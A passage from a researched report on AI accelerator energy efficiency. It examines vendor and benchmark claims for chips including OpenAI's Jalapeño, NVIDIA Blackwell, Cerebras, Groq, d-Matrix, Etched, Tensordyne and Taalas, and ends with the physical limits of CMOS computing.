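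Any larger lead has to come from wasting less time and using less energy to move data. OpenAI divided Jalapeño's cores and memory into slices, so each group of cores reads mostly from nearby memory. On a GPU, every request goes through a large shared memory system, and the chip needs big batches to hide the delay. Jalapeño's matrix units also accept small blocks, which reduces padding. Each core still has a cache, though many other AI chips replace caches with software-managed memory.

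#### How far to trust the results, and when the chip arrives

All the numbers came from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis's staff watched benchmark runs in its laboratory and checked that the models scored as well on a mathematics test as they do on NVIDIA's chips, but they didn't run the full set of tests themselves. Fixed-length requests are also easy to tune for. SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX* describes a second workload, AgentX, which consists of long coding sessions with many turns. These require the system to store large caches, move them between machines and send each conversation to the machine that holds its cache. No Jalapeño results for AgentX had appeared by August. OpenAI says its lead was even wider on its own largest models but gives no figures.

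OpenAI took its chip from initial design to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* explains that the count starts with the first detailed code for the circuits. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says this stage usually takes 18 months to two years. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first engineers to the tapeout in November 2025. AI models helped with the design and then wrote much of the low-level software.

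Development speed matters because GPUs improve while a rival chip is being developed. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but production will grow gradually during 2027, with most of the chips due towards the end of that year. By then, the GPU to compare it with will be Rubin or something newer. The revised version of Jalapeño, already at the factory in August, should be about 25 per cent more efficient than the one OpenAI tested.

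### Specialised machines and GPUs under one roof

Researchers at Harvard and Meta compared machines from several makers without building any of them. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, tested NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X against five specialised designs:

- Cerebras's CS-3, a single chip made from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory
- SambaNova's chips, whose memory and arithmetic units the software can rearrange for each model
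- Groq's chips, which have only on-chip memory, 0.23 gigabytes each
- the first generation of Gaudi, an AI chip now owned by Intel
- Google's TPUv5e

The team ran Llama language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, along with small programs that each tested one operation. They recorded power separately while a machine read the prompt and while it generated tokens, letting it return to idle in between. Every machine they could measure drew 75 to 100 per cent of its rated power while reading the prompt. The table gives their figures for the other states. The last column is calculated from those figures for a machine that generates tokens a quarter of the time and idles for the rest.

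| Machine | Power while generating tokens, share of rating | Idle power, share of rating | Energy per token, compared with constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 50–60% | 20% | 2.0 to 2.2 times |
| AMD MI300X | 80% | 20% | 1.8 times |
| Gaudi | 45–60% | 30% | 2.5 to 3.0 times |
| SambaNova | 75% | 40% | 2.6 times |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 100% | 80% | 3.4 times |

Golden and colleagues report that idle power is 10 to 60 per cent higher on the specialised machines. These figures make sense only as percentage points of rated power, since the GPUs idle at 20 per cent of their rating, Gaudi at 30 per cent and Cerebras at 80 per cent. Relative to its rating, an idle Cerebras machine draws four times as much power as an idle GPU.

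Part of this may come from how the team measured power. They used built-in sensors for the GPUs and Gaudi, but for Cerebras and SambaNova they took readings from the units that supply the whole machine with electricity, which can include fans, pumps and other equipment. The SambaNova readings also come from an older model than the one used in the speed tests.

A Cerebras machine can still use less energy than GPUs if it stays busy. Golden and colleagues calculate that it matches the energy per token of a 32-GPU H100 cluster when it works 34 per cent of the time. Because it draws 80 per cent of its full power when idle, it uses about 2.5 times as much energy per token at that level as it does in constant use. If the H100s in the comparison never idle, a fully busy Cerebras machine would therefore be about 2.5 times as efficient as the cluster. A company with steady demand would save a lot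 of energy, but it would lose that saving on a service that people use mainly during working hours.

#### Small batches, large batches and communication

The best machine also depends on the batch size. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights and very long prompts, Cerebras had the best combination of speed and energy for small batches. Chips from SambaNova, AMD, NVIDIA and Google overtook it as batches grew. These results come from a model of each machine, because the team couldn't vary the batch size on its Cerebras and Groq hardware.

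Groq looked efficient in the same calculation only when Golden and colleagues left out communication between chips. Each chip has so little memory that a large model needs hundreds of them, and exchanging data between them takes time and energy. In the small tests, one Groq chip multiplied matrices 14 times as fast as an H100, but it drew up to 19 times as much power as the other machines.

Golden and colleagues also report that Cerebras used 34,454 times less energy than an H100 system to send a byte over 161 millimetres, which is hard to accept at face value. At Dally's 0.1 pJ per bit per millimetre, moving a byte that far along a wire takes about 130 pJ. An A100 used about 64 pJ to send a byte to another chip in the measurements from the previous section, so the wires can't explain the ratio. Most of the H100's energy in the test was probably a fixed amount needed to start a transfer,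 which would matter much less for large transfers. The energy formula printed in the paper also divides power by time, when it should multiply them.

All of this hardware is several years old and the study includes no Blackwell GPU, so its rankings may become outdated sooner than its findings about idle power and software. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq hardware took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions prepared by Groq's engineers worked.

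### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The big cloud companies mostly publish their chips' speeds, which are a poor guide to energy use. Golden and colleagues had no power readings for Google's TPUv5e. In MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark, Google completed a pre-training test in 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of its current Ironwood TPUs, and in 31.96 minutes on 256 GB300 GPUs. That is about 13,900 chip-minutes for the TPUs and 8,200 for the GPUs. If both runs trained the same model, Ironwood would use less energy only if it drew less than about 820 watts, or 59 per cent of GB300's power. The comparison puts the TPU at a disadvantage, because thousands of chips lose more time to coordination than a few hundred.

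Amazon's new Trainium3SR system generates up to 2,200 tokens per second with a coding model, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. An added chip with on-chip memory generates the tokens. The article's only energy figure is for a single circuit, which AI agents redesigned to be nearly 30 per cent more efficient. Shan and colleagues write that Microsoft's chip programme has failed to get going, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's.

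### How fast GPUs themselves improve

In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, NVIDIA also claims that its Blackwell-generation GB300 delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, Hopper, on DeepSeek R1. Hopper includes the H100 and H200. The company attributes the gain to hardware and software together.

The figure varies widely by model. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives up to 25 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 for GLM5.1 and 10 for Kimi K2.6. Figures for the same model also differ, as Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports a company figure of 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

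The 50-fold gain combines several changes. In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026), AMD objects that NVIDIA compared 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction on GB300 with 8-bit numbers on Hopper. AMD sells competing GPUs, but its objection about formats is fair. In SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found GB300 up to 100 times as fast as an H100 when GB300 used 4-bit numbers, and up to 65 times as fast when both used 8-bit numbers, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of about 1.5. Their H100 used multi-token prediction and other current optimisations. If the speed ratios are per GPU, adjusting for GB300's higher power rating halves them to about 50 and 33.

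The connections between GPUs also matter. When each user received 60 tokens per second, a GPU in a 72-GPU GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 GPU of the same generation in a group of eight. Fast links to the other 71 GPUs let each one hold a smaller part of the model and serve more users with it. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle.

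Software improvements kept raising GPU results after the chips went on sale. Between October 2025 and February 2026, throughput per B200 doubled at some response speeds with one widely used inference program. GB200's maximum throughput rose by 20 per cent in just over a month. The H200's results barely changed over four months because its software was already close to what the hardware allows. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* also reports training gains of 20 to 85 per cent on unchanged NVIDIA hardware. A doubling from software is as large as Jalapeño's entire lead at peak throughput, so a specialised chip can lose its advantage without NVIDIA releasing a new GPU.

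#### What "up to" means

Every chip has a trade-off between total throughput and response speed. According to NVIDIA, a one-megawatt site of Hopper chips can produce 180,000 tokens per second in total, or 225 tokens per second for one user at the fastest setting. This works out at 5.6 joules per token at the highest throughput and 4,400 at the fastest response speed.

A newer chip can usually serve each user at higher speeds before its throughput collapses, so the ratio between the two chips is largest near the older chip's top speed. "Up to" figures normally come from that range. Patel and colleagues measured a 55-fold difference between the H100 and GB200 at 75 tokens per second for each user. Typical DeepSeek R1 services at the time ran at about 35 tokens per second, where the difference may be much smaller.

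A reported gain can also be large because it multiplies two separate gains. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) splits the 50-fold gain into 10 times as many tokens per second for each user and 5 times as many per megawatt. By that account, the energy per token fell to a fifth, and the remaining factor of 10 was speed for each user.

Some start-ups advertise tenfold savings, but a chip ten times as efficient as an H100 could be more or less efficient than a GB300, depending on the response speed at which its maker measured it.

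### Measuring chips by the agents they can serve

Peak FLOP/s does not capture most of these differences, because memory and communication often limit inference before arithmetic does. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index as an alternative. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, taking into account its low-precision arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, and links to other chips.

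A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, as when a coding agent rereads a long project before each small step. At 0.33 megabytes per token, as in the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section, this cache takes 86 gigabytes. An H100 can't hold even one such cache, while a GB300 can hold three. Newer models compress their caches, but memory still limits how many agents a chip can serve.

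On this index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, a much bigger difference than in peak 8-bit speed. The GB300 has twice the H200's power rating, so it serves about four times as many agents per watt. Rubin scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300 per GPU, or about 1.7 times as high per watt at 1,800 watts.

Industry-wide comparisons depend on how capacity is measured. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell GPUs made up half of the 8-bit computing capacity and 73 per cent of the capacity to run agents.

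The index is a calculation that leaves out how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. If other chips fall short by a similar factor, the ratios between them still hold, but a new chip with unfinished software would probably fall further short than an NVIDIA GPU.

Newer benchmarks measure this kind of work directly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, replays real coding sessions and reports how many agents a system can support at a set response speed per megawatt of measured power. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), from universities in Edinburgh and London, also covers chips from Cerebras and another AI chip maker, Tenstorrent.

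### The comparisons side by side

Ratios above 1 mean that the chip in the first column does more work for the same energy or rated power.

| Chip | Baseline | Workload | Ratio | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | CPUs and GPUs of its day | Neural-network inference | 30 to 80 | Google |
| Jalapeño | GB200 | GPT-OSS, peak throughput | 1.9 | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | GB300 | DeepSeek R1, peak throughput | 1.7 | OpenAI |
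| Jalapeño | GB300 | Kimi K2.5, peak throughput | 1.5 | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | GB300 with multi-token prediction | Peak throughput | About 1.5 | OpenAI, reported by TechRadar |
| Jalapeño | GB300 | DeepSeek R1, 169 tokens per second for each user | 104 | OpenAI |
| Jalapeño | Vera Rubin, early results | Output tokens per megawatt | Above 1 | Shan and colleagues, from the makers' results |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 32 H100s | Llama, Cerebras busy 34 per cent of the time | 1 | Golden and colleagues |
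| GB300 | Hopper | DeepSeek R1, most favourable speed | Up to 50 | NVIDIA, from SemiAnalysis data |
| GB300 | Hopper | Kimi K2.6, most favourable speed | Up to 10 | NVIDIA, from SemiAnalysis data |
| GB300 | H200 | Agents with 262,000 tokens of earlier text | About 4 | Calculated from Epoch AI's index and power ratings |

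## What could be gained from chips built for one kind of model, or for one model?

Jalapeño and Google's TPUs can run nearly any neural network. Several start-ups have designed more specialised chips, which give up memory capacity, the choice of model or even the ability to change the weights in return for a larger saving. Most of the figures for these chips come from the companies that sell them.

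### Keeping the weights on the chip

Groq's chip uses only SRAM, a fast kind of memory that can sit right beside the arithmetic circuits because it is made from ordinary transistors. ForkLog's *Set in silicon* says the chip also runs every operation at a set time. Avoiding off-chip memory saves most of the energy needed to read the weights. Based on the A100 measurements, reading 70 billion 16-bit weights takes 14.7 joules from off-chip memory and 1.8 joules from memory inside the cores.

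The drawback is capacity. Each Groq chip in Golden and colleagues' study holds 0.23 gigabytes, and a model with one trillion 8-bit weights fills 1,000 gigabytes:

1,000 GB ÷ 0.23 GB per chip ≈ 4,350 chips

With 4-bit weights it would take about 2,170 chips, and the users' key-value caches also need memory. Four Rubin GPUs could hold the 8-bit version.

A system with this many chips uses a lot of power even when it does little work. If we assume each chip draws 10 watts for leakage and clock signals, 4,350 chips would draw 43 kilowatts before doing any work. For one user at 600 tokens per second, that alone would be 72 joules per token. A system this large therefore also has to serve many people at once to be efficient.

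Groq's advantage in speed is clearer. *AI baked into silicon* gives about 600 tokens per second for Groq's chip and 230 for NVIDIA's H200. NVIDIA has licensed Groq's technology and now offers systems in which GPUs process the prompt and Groq chips generate the answer.

### Multiplying inside the memory

On Groq's chip, the weights still travel a short way from the memory to the arithmetic units. The start-up d-Matrix removes this step by building a multiplier into the memory cell, so only the inputs and the sums move. Analogue versions of this idea compute with voltages or currents, which are noisy, but d-Matrix avoids this noise by computing digitally.

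d-Matrix's Corsair card does 38 trillion operations per joule, according to ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Corsair In-Memory Computing For AI Inference at Hot Chips 2025*. Rubin peaks at 19 trillion on 4-bit numbers and 9.7 trillion on 8-bit ones, so Corsair is either twice or about four times as efficient, depending on whether its figure is for 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. For whole workloads, d-Matrix claims three times the energy efficiency of GPUs. If it used an H100 as the baseline, Rubin has already caught up, since it does 3.4 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at the same precision.

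A Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM, according to TechRadar's *Tech startup proposes a novel way to tackle massive LLMs*. Holding one trillion 8-bit weights in SRAM would therefore take 500 cards, or 63 servers with eight cards each. The card also has a larger, slower memory, but it has to move weights from there to the arithmetic units, as a GPU does, and so loses the energy saving.

At Corsair's launch, d-Matrix (2024) claimed that one server could generate 60,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, at one millisecond per token. At that speed each user receives 1,000 tokens per second, so the server would be serving 60 users at once. The claim for the 70-billion-weight model, 30,000 tokens per second from a whole rack at two milliseconds per token, also works out at 60 users. Corsair is thus meant for moderate batches and quick answers. Bhoja (2025) explains in *CORSAIR*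 that customers might want this because reasoning models write 10 to 100 times as many tokens as older ones, so memory has to be 10 to 100 times as fast to keep users from waiting longer.

### Chips for transformers only

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around the attention step. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched said a server with eight Sohus would process more than 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model and replace 160 H100s. It admitted that its chips would be useless if another kind of model replaced the transformer.

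Etched said that GPUs running language models achieve only about 30 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed, and that Sohu would achieve over 90 per cent because it needed so little control logic. Etched also calculated that the H100's matrix units contain about 270,000 multiply-add circuits of 10,000 transistors each. These circuits use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3 per cent, so a chip without the programmable parts would have room for far more multiply-add circuits.

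Neither number measures energy. Arithmetic circuits use little energy when idle, so tripling their use does not cut the energy per operation to a third. On an H100 at full speed, 16-bit arithmetic uses about 514 of the 700 watts. If the other 186 watts stay constant, raising the chip from 30 to 90 per cent of peak speed cuts the energy per operation from 1.15 pJ to 0.73 pJ, a factor of 1.6.

Extra arithmetic circuits also need power. Each token takes 140 billion operations in this model, so 500,000 tokens per second would require 8.75 petaFLOP/s from each Sohu. At the H100's 0.35 pJ per 8-bit operation, one chip would draw about 3,100 watts. Sohu therefore needed to use much less energy per operation as well as have more arithmetic circuits, and removing control logic provides only a small part of that energy saving.

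The workload Etched chose was also heavy in arithmetic. It assumed prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, and combined one user's prompt with the answers of 127 others. Each batch then needs 304 trillion operations and requires reading 212 gigabytes of weights and caches, or about 1,400 operations per byte. If the prompt and answer lengths are swapped, the figure falls below 140. An H200 can do about 200 16-bit operations for each byte it reads, so even a GPU would have spare arithmetic capacity. Reasoning models, which write long answers, are closer to this second case.

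#### What Etched delivered

The hardware that Etched presented in 2026 is quite different. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) says that other chips have to slow down as their arithmetic gets busier because they heat up. Etched runs the arithmetic at less than half the usual voltage and claims to sustain over 80 per cent of peak speed. Halving the voltage cuts the switching energy to a quarter. In the large multiplication described earlier, at most 63 to 71 per cent of a GPU's energy goes into arithmetic, so this would save at most about half of the total. But circuits run more slowly at a lower voltage, so the chip needs more of them.

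None of this depends on transformers, and Etched no longer limits its hardware to them. Etched (2026) calls the hardware "architecture-agnostic" and runs Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, on it. The company tells customers they no longer have to bet on one model design. The change suggests that the extra saving from supporting only transformers was too small to justify the risk.

The chip has shipped, but there is little public evidence of how well it performs. Etched delivered its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street, which said it had tested the chip and was pleased with the early results (Etched, 2026). Jane Street also led Etched's $700 million funding round in August, so it has an interest in the company's success. Etched had released no third-party benchmarks by the start of July, according to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments*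 (2026). Etched's August announcement contains no figures for speed or power.

The Dutch start-up EUCLYD claims that a fully programmable chip can be as efficient as a fixed one. Its first chip uses 4.1 pJ for one multiplication and one addition, according to IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026). An H100 at peak speed uses 1.4 pJ for the same two operations on 16-bit numbers, so 4.1 pJ is impressive only if it includes fetching the weight from memory. EUCLYD's planned rack would do about 8 trillion low-precision operations per joule. Rubin does 14 trillion per joule on 4-bit numbers, even counting the whole site's power, so any hundredfold advantage would have to come from EUCLYD's memory.

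### Turning multiplication into addition

Tensordyne's Napier chip stores numbers as logarithms. To multiply 8 by 32, it adds their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 5, and gets 8, the logarithm of the product, 256. An adder is smaller than a multiplier and uses less energy. But a neural network also has to add up the products, and there is no equally simple way to get the logarithm of 8 + 32 from 3 and 5. The chip therefore has to convert logarithms to ordinary numbers and back. Earlier designs lost too much time, energy and accuracy in these conversions. Tensordyne says its engineers have found an accurate method that takes little time and energy.

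Tensordyne claims that 72 Napiers run large language models four times as fast as a system of 72 GB300s, using a fifth of the power. That would be 20 times the work per joule. Converge Digest reports claims of up to 17 times as many tokens per watt and up to 13 times the throughput. Peddie, in *Tensordyne bets on math to beat Nvidia*, also reports the factor of 13, against a Blackwell rack. The figures roughly agree, because four 72-chip systems fit into one Napier rack, and 13 times the throughput per rack is a little over three times per system. But they all come from simulations, and Tensordyne had only just sent the design to the factory when it published them.

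The specifications allow a partial check. A full Napier rack is meant to do 608 petaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and draw about 120 kilowatts:

608 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 120,000 W ≈ 5.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

Rubin reaches about 7 × 10¹² when its share of the site's other equipment is included. So at peak speed, Napier's logarithmic arithmetic is no more efficient than the arithmetic of NVIDIA's newest GPU. Even if arithmetic used no energy, a GPU would be only 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient on large multiplications as it is now, because moving data and handling instructions use the rest of the energy.

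Most of a 17-fold advantage would have to come from other sources, such as Napier's fast links between chips. Response speed could also explain much of it, since Tensordyne advertises over 1,000 tokens per second for each user, far above the 169 at which GB300 fell 104-fold behind Jalapeño.

Before a chip is finished, a customer can imitate its number format on any computer to find out how much accuracy a model loses, and engineers can estimate its power use from the circuit design. But they can't yet know what clock speed the finished chips will reach, or how well the software will keep thousands of arithmetic units busy. Tensordyne has tested key parts of its technology on earlier chips, according to XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier*, but customers will have to adapt their models to it. The company planned to offer test systems through the cloud by the end of 2026 and to start selling the hardware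 in the second half of 2027.

### Wiring a model into the chip

Taalas, a Canadian company, makes the weights part of the circuit. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. HC1 stores them in mask ROM, a memory whose contents depend on the pattern of metal connections made in the factory. The chip also has some SRAM for the key-value cache and for small adjustments to the model.

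Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication. He didn't explain how, but the company's patents suggest a method. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a shared circuit can multiply each input by all 16 in advance. If the input is 5 and the weights run from 0 to 15, the results are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 75. A weight of 3 is then a connection to the wire that carries 15. The chip never fetches the weight and needs no separate multiplier for it.

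HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user, according to Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, which he calls nearly ten times as fast as the best competitor, at a tenth of the power. Taalas measured its own chip and NVIDIA's B200 for this comparison. *Hardwired* puts the card's power at about 200 watts and notes that no independent tests had appeared three weeks after the launch. At that power, a token takes

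200 W ÷ 17,000 tokens per second ≈ 0.012 J

An H200 that serves one user at 230 tokens per second and draws 50 to 60 per cent of its 700-watt rating uses 1.5 to 1.8 joules per token, at least 130 times as much as HC1. The gap is much smaller when the GPU is busy. With the H100's energies, 8-bit weights and a batch of 64, the calculation for this model gives 0.02 joules per token. Real servers use more than calculated, and Yang and Armour's 70-billion-weight model used at least six times the calculated amount under full load. If the same holds here, the GPU uses about 0.13 joules per token, about 11 times as much as HC1, which is close to the ratio Taalas claims.

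HC1 uses an average of 0.74 pJ for each of its 16 billion operations per token. This is about the same as an H100 at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, although HC1 is made with an older manufacturing process. HC1's advantage is that it reaches this efficiency with a single user and no batching.

HC1 also gives up some accuracy for speed. It mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic concedes that its answers are somewhat worse than those the same model gives on a GPU. The second generation, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers. Bajic planned to run a frontier model on it in the winter of 2026.

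#### Larger models

Taalas expects each of its next-generation chips to hold 20 billion weights. The table compares how many chips are needed to store one trillion weights, using 4 bits per weight where the chip allows a choice.

| Chip | Capacity | Chips for one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | 0.23 GB | 2,170 |
| d-Matrix Corsair (card) | 2 GB | 250 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion weights | 125 |
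| Taalas, next generation | 20 billion weights | 50 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB | 12 |
| Tensordyne Napier | 144 GB | 4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 2 |

Each of the 50 or 125 Taalas chips holds different weights, so each needs its own design. Electronics For You's *New ASIC Chip Embeds AI Models Directly Into Hardware* explains that the company keeps this affordable by changing only two metal layers between designs. A trillion-weight model would still need 100 to 250 custom layers in total. Taalas has simulated a multi-chip version of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, and *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for each user.

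AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. For example, a hard-wired chip could run the draft model in multi-token prediction while GPUs run the main model.

### How long a hard-wired model must stay in use

A new model needs new chips. Taalas says it can produce them within two months of receiving the weights, so a model that stays in use for six months leaves its chips four months of work. The energy saved has to repay the energy that went into making the chip within that time:

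hours to repay = manufacturing energy ÷ ((r − 1) × P × u)

Here P is the hard-wired card's power, r is how many times as much power GPUs need for the same work, and u is the share of time the card is busy. The table takes P as 0.2 kilowatts and assumes that making one card takes 100 kilowatt-hours and that the card costs $5,000. Its last column shows how long electricity savings alone would take to repay the purchase price at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

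| GPUs' power for the same work (r) | Share of time busy (u) | To repay the manufacturing energy | To repay the price through electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100% | 2 days | 3 years |
| 10 times | 25% | 9 days | 13 years |
| 3 times | 100% | 10 days | 14 years |
| 3 times | 25% | 6 weeks | 57 years |

A hard-wired chip saves more energy than it takes to make, even if its model stays in use for only a few months. If making the card took ten times as much energy as assumed, a heavily used one would still save that much energy in three weeks to three and a half months. But no language model stays in use long enough for the savings on electricity to cover the card's price.

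The financial case depends instead on replacing other expensive hardware. A busy HC1 produces 61 million tokens an hour. Cerebras charged 10 cents per million tokens for the same model in February 2026, so an hour's output would be worth about $6 at that price, and the card would pay for itself in about five weeks. That would require customers to buy 1.5 billion tokens a day from each card and to accept Llama 3.1 8B, which was already a year and a half old when HC1 appeared.

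Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* expect the chips to suit only stable, high-volume jobs such as fraud detection or customer service. One analyst, Manoj Chandra Jha, advises companies to treat the model and the chip as a single short-lived asset, because both lose their value when a better model comes out.

### Weights that keep changing

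Hard-wiring would save the most energy for a single brain-like mind that can't share its weights with others. At 4 bits per weight, HC1 uses about 0.37 pJ per stored bit for each pass through the network, including the arithmetic. At 100 passes per second, Cannell's network of 10¹⁵ bits would draw 37 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 megawatts for reading the weights from an H100's memory. The 37 kilowatts is 1,800 times the brain's power, and it leaves out the extra leakage from running so many chips so slowly. Unlike a brain, such a mind also couldn't change its weights.

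HC1 does allow some learning through low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves the fixed weights unchanged and adds a correction calculated from two much smaller grids of numbers. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 adapter has grids of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the original 16.8 million. These numbers are stored in SRAM, so they can be changed at any time. An adapter is often enough to specialise a model in one field, but probably too small for a lifetime of new knowledge. Training one also involves passing errors backwards through the fixed weights, which a chip wired to run forwards may be unable to do. In that case, a GPU would have to train the adapter and send it to the chip.

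Groq's, d-Matrix's, Etched's and Tensordyne's chips all keep their weights in rewritable memory, but low precision is a problem for learning on them. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and a single learning step is usually much smaller than the gap between two neighbouring values, so rounding would erase it. Training software therefore keeps a more precise copy of the weights, often with 32 bits each. For one trillion weights, that copy takes 4,000 gigabytes, which would fill 14 Rubins or 17,400 Groq chips.

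In-memory computing looks like the best match for a system that learns by itself, because such a system can't batch its requests with those of other users. A card like Corsair could keep the precise copy of the weights in its larger, slower memory and update the weights in SRAM from time to time, which would avoid moving every weight after every small lesson. The obstacle is capacity, since Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate for a brain's memory, 59 terabytes, would take 29,500 cards at 2 gigabytes per card.

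## How efficient can conventional chips become before physics stops them?

Whether a chip keeps its weights in memory or in its wiring, it computes by switching transistors and charging wires, and every switch gives off heat. The Landauer limit, the best-known physical minimum for that heat, is so far below what chips produce today that it hardly restricts them. The limits for today's kinds of transistors and wires are much closer to current levels, and researchers disagree about how close.

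### The least heat for erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever it was before. The bit starts in either of two states and ends in one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the bit and its surroundings together can't fall, so the surroundings have to make up for the lost state, which they do by taking in heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum in 1961, according to Physics World. It is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is

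1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J

Physicists first measured this heat in 2012 by tracking a tiny bead as it moved between two wells made of laser light (Johnston 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases bits. If a chip adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit sum and discards the originals, it has erased 8 bits. A computer could avoid the minimum energy needed to erase bits by never discarding information, so that it could run every step backwards. Charles Bennett began studying this approach, called reversible computing, in 1973, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, but today's commercial chips don't use it.

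A usable bit also needs more than kT ln 2 to hold its value against thermal noise. If an energy barrier E separates 0 from 1, the chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT). The table applies this formula to an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, assuming a tenth of its transistors switch each cycle. An electronvolt (eV) is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

| Energy per switch | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Chance of error | Errors in an H100 |
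|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV | 1 | 1 in 2 | 7 × 10¹⁸ per second |
| 0.1 eV | 6 | 1 in 50 | 3 × 10¹⁷ per second |
| 0.5 eV | 28 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁰ per second |
| 1 eV | 56 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 230 per second |
| 1.5 eV | 84 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | One every 12 days |

Erasing bits faster takes more energy, so a chip can only approach the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 by erasing very slowly. Present chips use far more energy than any of these values. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, switching one logic gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

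### The ceiling for CMOS chips

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations per joule it could ever reach. They considered only digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic apart and lose the energy of each switch as heat. They also assumed 4-bit numbers, which need the least energy. Their formula for the energy of one operation adds the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

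E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Input | Range | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 10⁻¹⁶ J or more per gate |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | – |
| C, capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V |

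The range for Q is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability. For N, Ho and colleagues started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch at each step, N is 30. If the chip needs ten times as many transistors for control and all of them switch, N is 3,000.

A wire stores charge, and the chip loses energy each time it charges or discharges the wire. Capacitance, the charge a wire stores per volt, has stayed about the same per metre since 2007. Thinner wires store slightly less charge but have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance at most fourfold, so the tenfold reduction at the low end of the range is optimistic. Wires also get shorter as transistors shrink. The 190-nanometre figure comes from an industry forecast for 2037, and the 12.5-nanometre figure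 is based on transistors only about five silicon crystal cells apart.

Voltage matters most because energy use rises with its square. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it then passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex circuits. Some studies find that 0.2 volts uses the least energy, while others put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

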